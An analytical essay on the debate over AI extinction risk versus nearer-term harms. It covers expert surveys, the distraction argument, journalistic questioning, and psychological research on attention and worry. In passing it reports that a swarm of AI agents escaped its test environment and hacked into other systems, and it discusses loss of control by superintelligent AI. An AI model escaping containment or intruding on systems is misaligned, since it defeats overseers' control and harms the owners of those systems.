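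The wording of the questions matters too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for how it framed the 2023 question about extinction. The 2022 question behind Tegmark's figure seems fairer, because it offered good outcomes alongside bad ones. But other answers show that these forecasts are unstable. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap of about 70 years between such similar milestones. They warn that AI researchers are not forecasting experts and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

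The latest survey also provides evidence against the view that concern about nearer-term harms is a form of denial. According to Portfolio, 83% of the researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a very powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Many of these researchers evidently think that extinction is a real possibility but still worry more about something else.

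Tegmark says that denial is common among AI experts too. He would then be relying on their judgement for the 10% but dismissing it when they say what worries them most. That is defensible if a technical education helps people estimate a danger but not decide how much it matters, though it isn't clear that it helps much with either.

### Where AI differs from an asteroid

Once astronomers have observed an asteroid enough to calculate its orbit, further observations should move the probability of impact towards zero or one. A 10% chance of impact therefore reflects the remaining measurement error. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is estimating the likelihood of something that has never happened, and no observation is likely to settle the question soon.

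Astronomers would mostly agree on an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth, because they share the data and the physics. If half of them put it at 10% or more and a quarter said zero, someone would check the calculations. Tegmark's asteroid analogy is strange in this respect, because it gives astronomers the disagreements of AI researchers. In the December 2024 survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that a non-expert can normally trust a consensus, but that this field can't agree on anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes some of the disagreement to people meaning different things by "doom" and making different assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

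AI can do damage on any scale, whereas a comet either hits or misses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in spring 2026 on how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, but the forecasts make a question about smaller disasters look less frivolous than it would if the threat were a comet.

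Companies are building AI, whereas nobody builds a comet. In principle this makes the danger easier to avoid, because the companies could stop, but it also means that powerful people have reasons to continue. Shapira thinks AI is a harder problem than climate change for this reason. Solar power can replace fossil fuels, but he knows of no substitute for AI, which now writes the code in his own job as a software engineer. The mining plot in *Don't Look Up* fits this situation better than the comet does.

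Tegmark says the scientists in the film have a workable plan, but admits that he and his colleagues have failed to develop a trustworthy one for aligning superintelligence. He wants more time, starting with a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, so that safety standards can catch up.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed far more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved after the summer's incidents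 and Coxon's resignation, but the two surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend.

### Whether uncertainty justifies a change of subject

Tegmark's defenders can accept all of these differences. If astronomers found an asteroid and could not work out its orbit, people would want more telescopes pointed at it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that nobody has access to an objective probability, but that scenarios knowledgeable people take so seriously deserve attention.

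One reader of Hanania's post thinks a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since either is far too high. If so, most of the disagreement among researchers should make little difference to what governments do. Another reader notes that some low forecasts probably assume governments will restrict AI. If a forecaster says 2% because he expects strict regulation, his forecast is not a reason to forgo that regulation.

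Critics reply that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. The subtitle of Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), an article about the letter from Tegmark's institute, makes this point. The objection is fair against anyone whose evidence is a film, but weaker against Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which a sceptic has to answer on its merits.

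But sceptics can do that, and many do. LeCun and Jerry Kaplan say openly that they don't believe in the danger, so they aren't avoiding it. A person who hears a prediction of extinction and asks about unemployment has neither accepted the prediction nor disputed it, which leaves the speaker with nothing to respond to. A listener who is unsure can ask how likely extinction is, how it would happen and what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Nicholas Thompson asked Geoffrey Hinton questions like these before asking what his son should study. This seems to be the best part of the case for calling redirection an evasion, and it holds even if the true risk is small.

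However, it shows only that a warning deserves an answer, not that the rest of the conversation must be about it. Someone who knows about employment but can't judge claims about superintelligence may move on to jobs because they have something to contribute there.

### What the film's co-author said

David Sirota had heard the warning long before Shapira interviewed him in April 2026. He had already hosted Tegmark on his podcast, Lever Time. The episode description put the replacement of human labour first and gave the probability of a Terminator as "small". In the interview, Shapira told Sirota that people who warn about AI are in the position of the film's scientists, except that they may have a few years instead of six months.

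Sirota accepted the comparison. He said that superintelligence frightened him as contact with intelligent aliens would, because humans know how they have treated other species. He felt "inside of our movie" when he saw that politicians barely discussed the danger and that the Trump administration was trying to prevent regulation. His explanation for the neglect, close to Tegmark's cynical one, was that there was a lot of money to be made in the short term and that people feared China would get ahead.

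Even so, Sirota put climate change, not AI, at the top of his pyramid of problems. He also included AI, which was "obviously up there," and, within the United States, people who can't afford the medical care they need to stay alive. Shapira asked him to imagine that humanity had died out by 2100 and to guess the cause. Sirota said he might have named AI a few weeks earlier, but the situation in Iran had made him more afraid of nuclear war. His high probability of doom covers all causes, not just AI, because Shapira had asked how likely it was that we are doomed without specifying a cause.

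It would be hard to call any of this evasion. Sirota had doubts about predictions of mass unemployment because the companies making them are also selling their technology to investors. He discussed superintelligence for most of the half hour after Shapira raised it.

The two men also agreed that companies should at least pause construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Sirota listed the effects on the environment, energy, jobs and human survival, and told listeners to take their pick. Shapira picked survival, because he thought it mattered far more than the others. Sirota replied that people who don't believe in existential risk can still object to a higher electricity bill.

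## The case that the nearer-term question is the right one

The day after Peter Doocy and Karine Jean-Pierre joked about the end of the world, a group of AI researchers responded to the open letter behind Doocy's question. The group, which included Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Their statement, published through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to imaginary risks and away from what companies were already doing.

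They listed three continuing harms that the letter ignored: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs.

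In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature took the same side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors had two main complaints. They argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and could lead to dangerous new weapons. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

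Critics of extinction talk make several different claims, often in the same article, and a reader can accept one and reject another:

- Present harms have identifiable victims.
- Extinction scenarios are too speculative to guide action.
- Talk of doom advertises the product.
- It gives company leaders control of the policy debate.
- Asking about jobs is what accountable journalism does with a powerful source.

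### People whom AI has already harmed

Bender and Hanna begin *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype* with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. A reporter can look for the victims of these harms, ask what happened to them and try to find out who was responsible. Mark O'Connell, a victim of another nearer-term harm, spent some months about a decade ago listening to people who warned about superintelligence, but he did not believe them. Anthropic now owes him several thousand dollars, his share of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, as he explains in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). The company owes him this money whether or not its researchers are right about extinction.

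The most serious example comes from Gaza. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* summarises a 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to produce lists of people to kill. He said the army used another system, "Where's Daddy?", to track them to their families' homes so that it could bomb them there. If Abraham is right, the software did what the army wanted, so making AI more obedient would not have saved anyone.

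Wealthier people may find the nearer-term harms of AI easy to overlook. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker points out that most people in the technology industry don't need to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan.

This argument supports some nearer-term questions better than others. Someone who objects to speculation has a better reason to ask about a wrongful arrest than about the labour market in ten years. When Senator Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about jobs in 2023, he was asking about a future that Altman called hard to predict, not about anyone who had already lost work. DAIR's statement mentions exploited workers and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, but not mass unemployment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, counts the prediction that AI will take our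 jobs among the industry's earlier exaggerations.

The claim about victims would hold even if the extinction risk were substantial, because multiplying probabilities by numbers of deaths leaves out what a company or an army owes to people it has already harmed. But Max Tegmark also wants more attention for present harms, so he can accept this claim without changing his other views.

### Whether extinction is too speculative to act on

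Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) sums up the doubt as "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals". Language models would have to develop into AGI, for which there is no hard evidence, and AGI would then have to threaten humanity. Each extra step makes the whole scenario less likely, though not necessarily unlikely enough to ignore. If each of three steps has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is one in eight.

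Nathan Hamiel, who writes about emerging technology, thinks predictions of extinction mostly leave out the steps that would lead to it. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) advises people to ask anyone who predicts extinction exactly how it would happen. He says the usual answer is that a very powerful AI will figure something out, an answer he calls magic. His best evidence is a report by RAND, an American research organisation, whose researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely create an extinction threat, but said they could not rule it out. Hamiel thinks nobody ever rules anything out, and that people then mistake this uncertainty for a reason to be afraid. He is less dismissive of permanent disempowerment and puts its probability above zero.

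Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns grow exponentially as people forecast further ahead, so planning around distant forecasts is impractical. This argument was more persuasive against predictions for the end of the century than it is against Jacob Coxon's, which concern the next few years. Anyone who rejects his timing needs another argument, such as Hamiel's.

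Price and Connelly, who have both led Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reply to Nature that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home someone with a life-threatening heart problem is much worse than testing someone who doesn't have one. For AI risks that threaten the species, they suggest a rough upper limit equal to the accident rate of commercial aviation, which they put at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. They argue that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with anything like that confidence.

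This asks too much of sceptics, because nobody can show that an unprecedented disaster has less than a one in 10 million chance of happening. Price and Connelly are more convincing when they say that people should listen to experts who are warning them. Nature's editors wanted people to stop talking about a danger that many leading AI researchers take seriously, and they needed a better reason than that other dangers are closer.

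Even people who accept the danger may not know what to do about it. An essay in Undark predicts that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) is much more specific, arguing that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments if they believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

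If the extinction risk were substantial, the objection that it is too speculative would mostly fail. The only remaining doubt would be whether anything people do would reduce the risk, and shutting down data centres is a specific, though drastic, proposal for doing that.

### Whether warnings of extinction are advertising

Hamiel calls these warnings the "human extinction humble brag". An executive who says that his company's technology could destroy humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Altman is the usual example. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him calling the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history, and explains the statement as part of OpenAI's marketing.

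If marketing were the main reason for the warnings, people with nothing to sell would have little reason to give them. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which is hostile to the warnings, notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. O'Connell heard the same warnings about ten years ago, when AI was an abstract idea to most people and there was almost no product to advertise.

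Critics can reply that people without a model to sell may gain in other ways. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that Silicon Valley donors have given many millions to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These rewards might encourage someone to keep issuing warnings, but they are a weaker explanation for Hinton, who was already famous and had a job at Google.

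Either side can also use the financial argument. According to DAIR's statement, many academics who work on AI depend on Silicon Valley for money and therefore shouldn't be the ones to decide AI's future. Tegmark cites the same dependence to explain why academics keep quiet about superintelligence. Without evidence of how the money changes what people say, this dependence can't support both conclusions.

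Émile Torres, one of the harshest critics of the AI companies, belonged from 2009 to 2019 to the movement that Torres believes produced those companies. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that the founders wanted to bring about a utopia of digital beings spread across the universe, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT came out in 2022. If Torres is right, the people who warn of catastrophe may be sincere and still wrong.

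If the warnings were meant as advertising, they did not seem to be working in September 2026. AI stocks fell, as Natasha Lennard (2026) acknowledges in her Intercept article, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. According to Big Technology, the warnings could lead to hearings and pauses in data-centre construction just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Hamiel replies that if the companies disliked Coxon's story, they would have tried to silence him or argue back. But Coxon's colleagues may have said nothing against him because they agreed with him, as Evan Hubinger publicly did.

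Another explanation, from The Contrarian, is that a slowdown might give some companies time to increase their profits before they go public. The theory can now explain both an executive who races ahead and one who asks everyone to slow down, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it.

Some companies paused training or withheld models in 2026, which is better evidence of concern than their executives' statements. A company gives up little by calling for an industry-wide slowdown until rivals agree, but it may lose customers to them if it holds back its own model. A pause can be good publicity, but marketing alone is a poor explanation for giving up sales. The company may still be more afraid of lawsuits or hackers than of extinction.

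Doom talk could advertise the product even if the risk were substantial. Smoke alarm companies profit from fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. In that case, the advertising would not be a reason to dismiss the warning. Lennard doesn't rely on the advertising argument. She thinks people could waste a lot of time speculating about what executives believe, and that talk of existential risk is convenient for executives whether or not they mean it.

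### Who controls the policy debate

In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026) argues that to raise money, AI executives have to tell investors that AI will transform the world. But if that is even partly true, he argues, private companies are hardly the right ones to be in charge of it. He thinks executives deal with this problem by funding interesting projects with little effect, such as university ethics centres and research into model safety, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. His main example is Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which produced an institute to test AI models.

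An earlier article in The Nation gives a better example, because it compares what an executive said with what he did. Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the EU went ahead with regulation. At about the same time, he proposed a system that would allow only companies with enough money to invest in safety to develop AI. That would have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors.

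David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, makes a related accusation from the right. In a post that The Nation quotes, he says that Anthropic is using fear to get regulation that suits it, whereas Mulgan thinks talk of risk takes the place of regulation. Both think executives are manipulating the public, but they disagree about what the executives want, and each could be right about a different company.

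Lennard finds it suspicious that the executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, when opposition to data centres was growing across the political spectrum and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Coxon's resignation a few days earlier is a simpler explanation for why executives were talking about extinction that week, though it doesn't explain who benefited.

The Contrarian describes superintelligence as an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to take it. Discussing what an AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. DAIR's researchers made the same point in 2023, writing that responsibility lies with the builders, not their creations.

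Of the five claims, this one would become stronger if the extinction risk were substantial, because leaving a technology to a few executives is worse if it might kill everyone. The claim would also give the critics common ground with Coxon, who quit because he did not trust the companies to make these decisions responsibly.

### The distraction argument, step by step

Several of these claims come together in the distraction argument, which Swoboda and colleagues set out roughly as follows:

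1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
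3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Readers who discount executives' statements because of their interests have a similar reason for caution here.

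Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment surged, with funding for generative AI rising almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings, since it both attracted investment and made people more worried. They add that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. A defender of the nearer-term question can answer that warnings may have added to a boom they did not start, and that nobody has measured whether they did. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) makes the narrower claim that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats. Money that pays a philosopher can't also pay someone to check hiring software for bias, but it matters whether the donor would otherwise have funded those checks.

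Swoboda and colleagues respond to the complaint that executives dominate the debate by pointing out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. Executives already had power and money, and in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, they have used them to play down risks. The tobacco comparison is weak, because the harm cigarettes do is not a selling point, whereas the abilities that would make an AI dangerous might also make it useful to customers. A defender of the nearer-term question can also say that existing power explains why executives get a hearing, but not why interviewers treat them as the experts on what their products will do to society. Prospect's article quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

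Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's response in 2024 when its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pictures unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which looks more like suppressing discussion of risk than encouraging it. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company that has to apologise for present failures may still prefer to discuss distant ones when it can choose the subject. It may also talk about risk in general while hiding its own problems.

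The evidence about politicians is the strongest part of their reply. California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. A defender of Mulgan's theory can point out that the veto fits it quite well, since companies got a long discussion of catastrophe without a law about it. And a list of the laws passed can't show how many more politicians might have passed if they had spent less time on extinction.

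Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about existential risk may make people more interested in other risks, citing search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. But time in a parliamentary hearing and space on a newspaper's front page are limited. Swoboda and colleagues admit that there may be some trade-offs, for example if regulators have to choose between cleaning biased training data and guarding against a loss of control. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested whether public concern about one risk displaces concern about another, but their experiments could not show how legislators divide their time.

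The argument as reconstructed relies on all four effects together, but a defender doesn't need them all. If executives' dominance alone drew attention away from present harms, talk of existential risk would be a distraction even if it didn't influence investment or legislation.

Even a successful version of the distraction argument would not show that people should stop talking about extinction. If the extinction risk were substantial, some distraction would be worth accepting, and critics would have to show that the warnings were doing more harm than good. Most of the disagreement about distraction therefore comes from different estimates of the risk.

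### What to ask a powerful source

On 9 September 2026, Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was not unreasonable. She replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's article cites this as an example of interviewers who have learned to be amazed. Jones complains that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. Prévost's column for a French media-criticism site, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026), calls the coverage a journalistic failure that delighted the industry.

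These critics wanted Derbyshire to question Hinton's claim more closely, and none of them suggests that she should have asked him about jobs instead. Hamiel's advice, to ask how extinction would happen, keeps to the same subject.

Torres wants reporters to spend more time on superintelligence. Torres's appeal to journalists lists seven questions that anyone covering the subject should be able to answer, beginning with one about the ideology of the people building it. Torres believes that if a superintelligence turned out as its builders hope, it would help digital successors replace us, and our species would almost certainly die out. This is also a warning of extinction, and a reporter who answered it with a question about unemployment would be redirecting Torres just as others have redirected Yampolskiy.

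So the case for asking about jobs depends on who is answering. In 2023 Altman ran the company that made GPT-4, and its customers' decisions about staff were partly his responsibility. A senator could ask him which kinds of work GPT-4 would replace and check his answer a few years later, so he had good reason to prefer a vague question about his nightmares. Hinton and Coxon had both left their companies, so asking them about jobs might be interesting but would not hold anybody powerful to account.

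Even if the extinction risk were substantial, reporters would be right to ask company leaders about jobs. They would have an even better reason to ask the question that follows from Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's argument: if the leaders believe their own warnings, why are their data centres still running?

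## The case that ordinary attention and news routines explain it

People tend to focus on whatever is familiar, recent and easy to picture, and editors do much the same for professional reasons. This may be why someone answers a warning of extinction with a question about jobs, even if they aren't avoiding the subject and don't think jobs matter more. Psychologists have tested several versions of this idea, but mostly with gambles, diseases or climate change, so applying their results to AI involves some guesswork.

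### Answering an easier question

In their 2002 chapter *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick proposed that people often respond to a hard question by answering an easier one, usually without noticing. They called this attribute substitution. It happens when the answer to the hard question doesn't come readily to mind, the answer to a related question does, and the person doesn't stop to check.

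In a well-known experiment published in 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. The students had apparently judged their lives as a whole by their love lives, which they had just been thinking about.

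Someone who hears that AI could end humanity has to weigh arguments about machines that don't exist yet to decide how worried to be. Saying how worried he is about his job is much easier, so he may answer that question instead. Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent such shortcuts. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman recalled that his first paper with Amos Tversky found systematic errors in the casual statistical judgements of researchers who knew statistics well.

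Kahneman and Frederick used substitution to explain quick, intuitive judgements. Senators usually prepare their questions, so substitution may not explain Senator Blumenthal's suggestion that Sam Altman's warning might have been about jobs, although it looks like an example. Substitution better fits the conference audiences Roman Yampolskiy described, who asked about their jobs soon after he told them they were going to die. A researcher could test this by asking those people whether they had responded to what he said. They should believe they had if substitution is the cause, but know they hadn't if they changed the subject on purpose.

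### What feels close

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) asked why global warming did not yet scare people. One of her answers draws on a suggestion by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Someone going to a conference in two years thinks of it only as a diary entry, but someone leaving for one on Monday thinks about the practical details of the trip. Those details evoke emotion, so the distant event stirs less feeling.

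Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, place, likelihood or social closeness. A daughter's first job is close in all four respects. If Jacob Coxon is right, extinction may be close in time, but it can still feel distant because the listener thinks it unlikely or can't imagine it. Distance in time alone seems a weak explanation, because Yampolskiy's audiences asked about jobs even after he told them they had two years left.

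Weber criticises a related explanation, that people discount future costs steeply when the alternative is a benefit today, as mostly a restatement of the behaviour. The same objection applies to psychological distance unless researchers measure how distant a danger feels separately from how much people care about it.

She puts more weight on whether people have experienced a danger or only heard it described. In an experiment with two colleagues, people chose between a deck of cards that always paid $9 and one that paid $10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Both decks pay $9 on average. Of the people who saw the odds on a pie chart, 72% preferred the sure $9. Of those who learned the odds by drawing cards, only 24% did. People who learn this way give the most weight to recent draws, and a rare bad outcome has usually not come up recently.

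Many people have lost a job or watched someone else lose one, but nobody has experienced human extinction, so anyone who judged by experience alone would give it no weight. Weber thinks climate scientists are more alarmed than the public partly because some of them have seen the effects of warming in the Arctic firsthand. People who work on the most capable AI models may be more alarmed for a similar reason, though people who already feared AI may also have been more likely to take jobs at companies like Anthropic.

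### What comes to mind

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman described another shortcut, availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. They asked people whether certain letters, including K, appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. Most people chose the start because it is easier to think of words that begin with a given letter, but K is more common in third place. Examples of layoffs are easy to recall, while most people's only examples of machines wiping out humanity come from films.

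The Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes warns that people can overestimate or underestimate a risk depending on how easily examples come to mind. She asks anxious readers how likely it is that a swarm of rogue drones will destroy their cottage. But she also notes that readers may have shrugged when a swarm of AI agents recently escaped from its test environment and hacked into other systems, because it did not break into their own email.

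Weber's card experiment points to a similar instability. People who learn from experience underrate rare events most of the time, then overreact when one occurs. If this applies to AI, people should ask less about jobs after a frightening incident, then return to the subject as they forget the incident. Someone who became much more afraid of superintelligence after the July attack on Hugging Face would be relying on the same shortcut as someone who thinks only of layoffs.

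### Eight billion people

An expected-value calculation treats 8 billion deaths as 80,000 times as bad as 100,000, but people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman argued that people imagine one exhausted bird covered in oil and offer an amount that matches how they feel about it, which is another example of attribute substitution.

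Something similar happens with human victims. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found in 2007 that people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

Extinction also prevents future generations from ever living, but people don't automatically count them. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most participants did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with the death of 80% of humanity. Most did think so when the researchers asked them to imagine that the future would otherwise be extremely good. Keynes similarly advises her readers to think about what humanity would lose.

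Insensitivity to numbers can explain why extinction doesn't feel thousands of times worse than mass unemployment, but not why anyone would prefer to talk about unemployment. If the size of a disaster adds little to people's feelings, vividness may decide which subject they choose, and one laid-off worker is easier to picture than human extinction.

### Thoughts of death

In the 1980s Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory, the idea that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs and roles that make their lives seem meaningful and lasting. In an early experiment, published in 1989, judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own deaths set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers inferred that thinking about death had made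 the judges defend their moral values more fiercely.

The theory's founders later added that people who are consciously thinking about death push the thought away by distracting themselves or telling themselves that it is a long way off. A question about careers could distract them, and it might also reassure them, since it assumes that there will be careers. This explanation is the closest to Max Tegmark's charge of evasion, but people who change the subject for this reason may not know why they are doing it, so it would be harsh to blame them.

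Of the proposed explanations, terror management theory has the weakest evidence. Many Labs 4 repeated a classic experiment on the theory in more than a dozen laboratories and could not reproduce the result, with or without help from the original researchers. Peter Doocy's deadpan delivery is a simpler explanation for the laughter at the White House than nervousness about death.

### Whether people run out of worry

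Perhaps people who are already worried about rent and work have no worry left for superintelligence. Under the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so one worry crowds out another.

Weber credits the idea to a 1991 study by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, which asked whether people would rather have two emotional events happen together or on separate days. They suggested that people like to spread bad events out because their emotional resources are limited and need time to recover. The study was not about public dangers, but Weber later applied the idea to environmental concern.

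She and two colleagues tested it on farmers in Argentina. The farmers made planting decisions for an imaginary season and rated how much they worried about politics, the weather and prices, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then did the same with a forecast of unfavourable weather. Their worry about the weather went up and their worry about politics went down, although nothing about politics had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the weather, with correlations of about −0.5. But rating several worries side by side may have encouraged the farmers to rank them.

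COVID-19 gave researchers a much bigger test, because a new and frightening danger appeared almost everywhere at once. If people can only worry about so much, their concern about climate change should have fallen.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, when Britain was under fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", their rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In a direct comparison, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. Over much the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half.

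The study is an imperfect test of worry. Evensen and colleagues measured beliefs about how serious and how real climate change was, which people may keep even when they feel less anxious. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys and might have offset any drop in concern caused by the pandemic. However, people who had heard about those events did not change their views more than people who hadn't.

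*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people have a limited supply of worry or just limited attention, two possibilities that earlier studies had often failed to separate. The team collected data in the United States, Italy and China and found that, as people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. One of the researchers, Weber, was the leading proponent of the finite pool of worry.

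The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that people whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to become more worried about climate change too.

Other studies disagree more about worry than about attention. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted links that Americans shared on Facebook. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed a panel of Norwegians. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examines emotional words in posts about the climate.

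| Study | Evidence | Attention to climate change | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | 1,858 people in the UK; about 124 million tweets | Fell from 0.145% to 0.064% of tweets | Almost no change in perceived seriousness |
| Sisco and colleagues, 2020 figures | About 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles | Fell | Did not fall |
| Spisak and colleagues | All links shared on Facebook in the US, August 2019 to December 2020 | Fell from 0.25% to 0.05% of links | – |
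| Gregersen and colleagues | 7,998 people in Norway | – | Small fall |
| *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* | Nearly 24 million climate tweets, 2018 to 2022 | – | Less fear and anxiety in tweets when COVID-19 surged |

The study of emotional words is the best evidence in the table for the finite pool of worry, and it took account of news coverage, disasters and the 2020 election. But the most anxious people may have switched from posting about the climate to posting about the virus. The remaining climate tweets would then be calmer even if nobody had become less worried. The surveys that followed the same people over time avoid this problem, and found little or no fall in concern.

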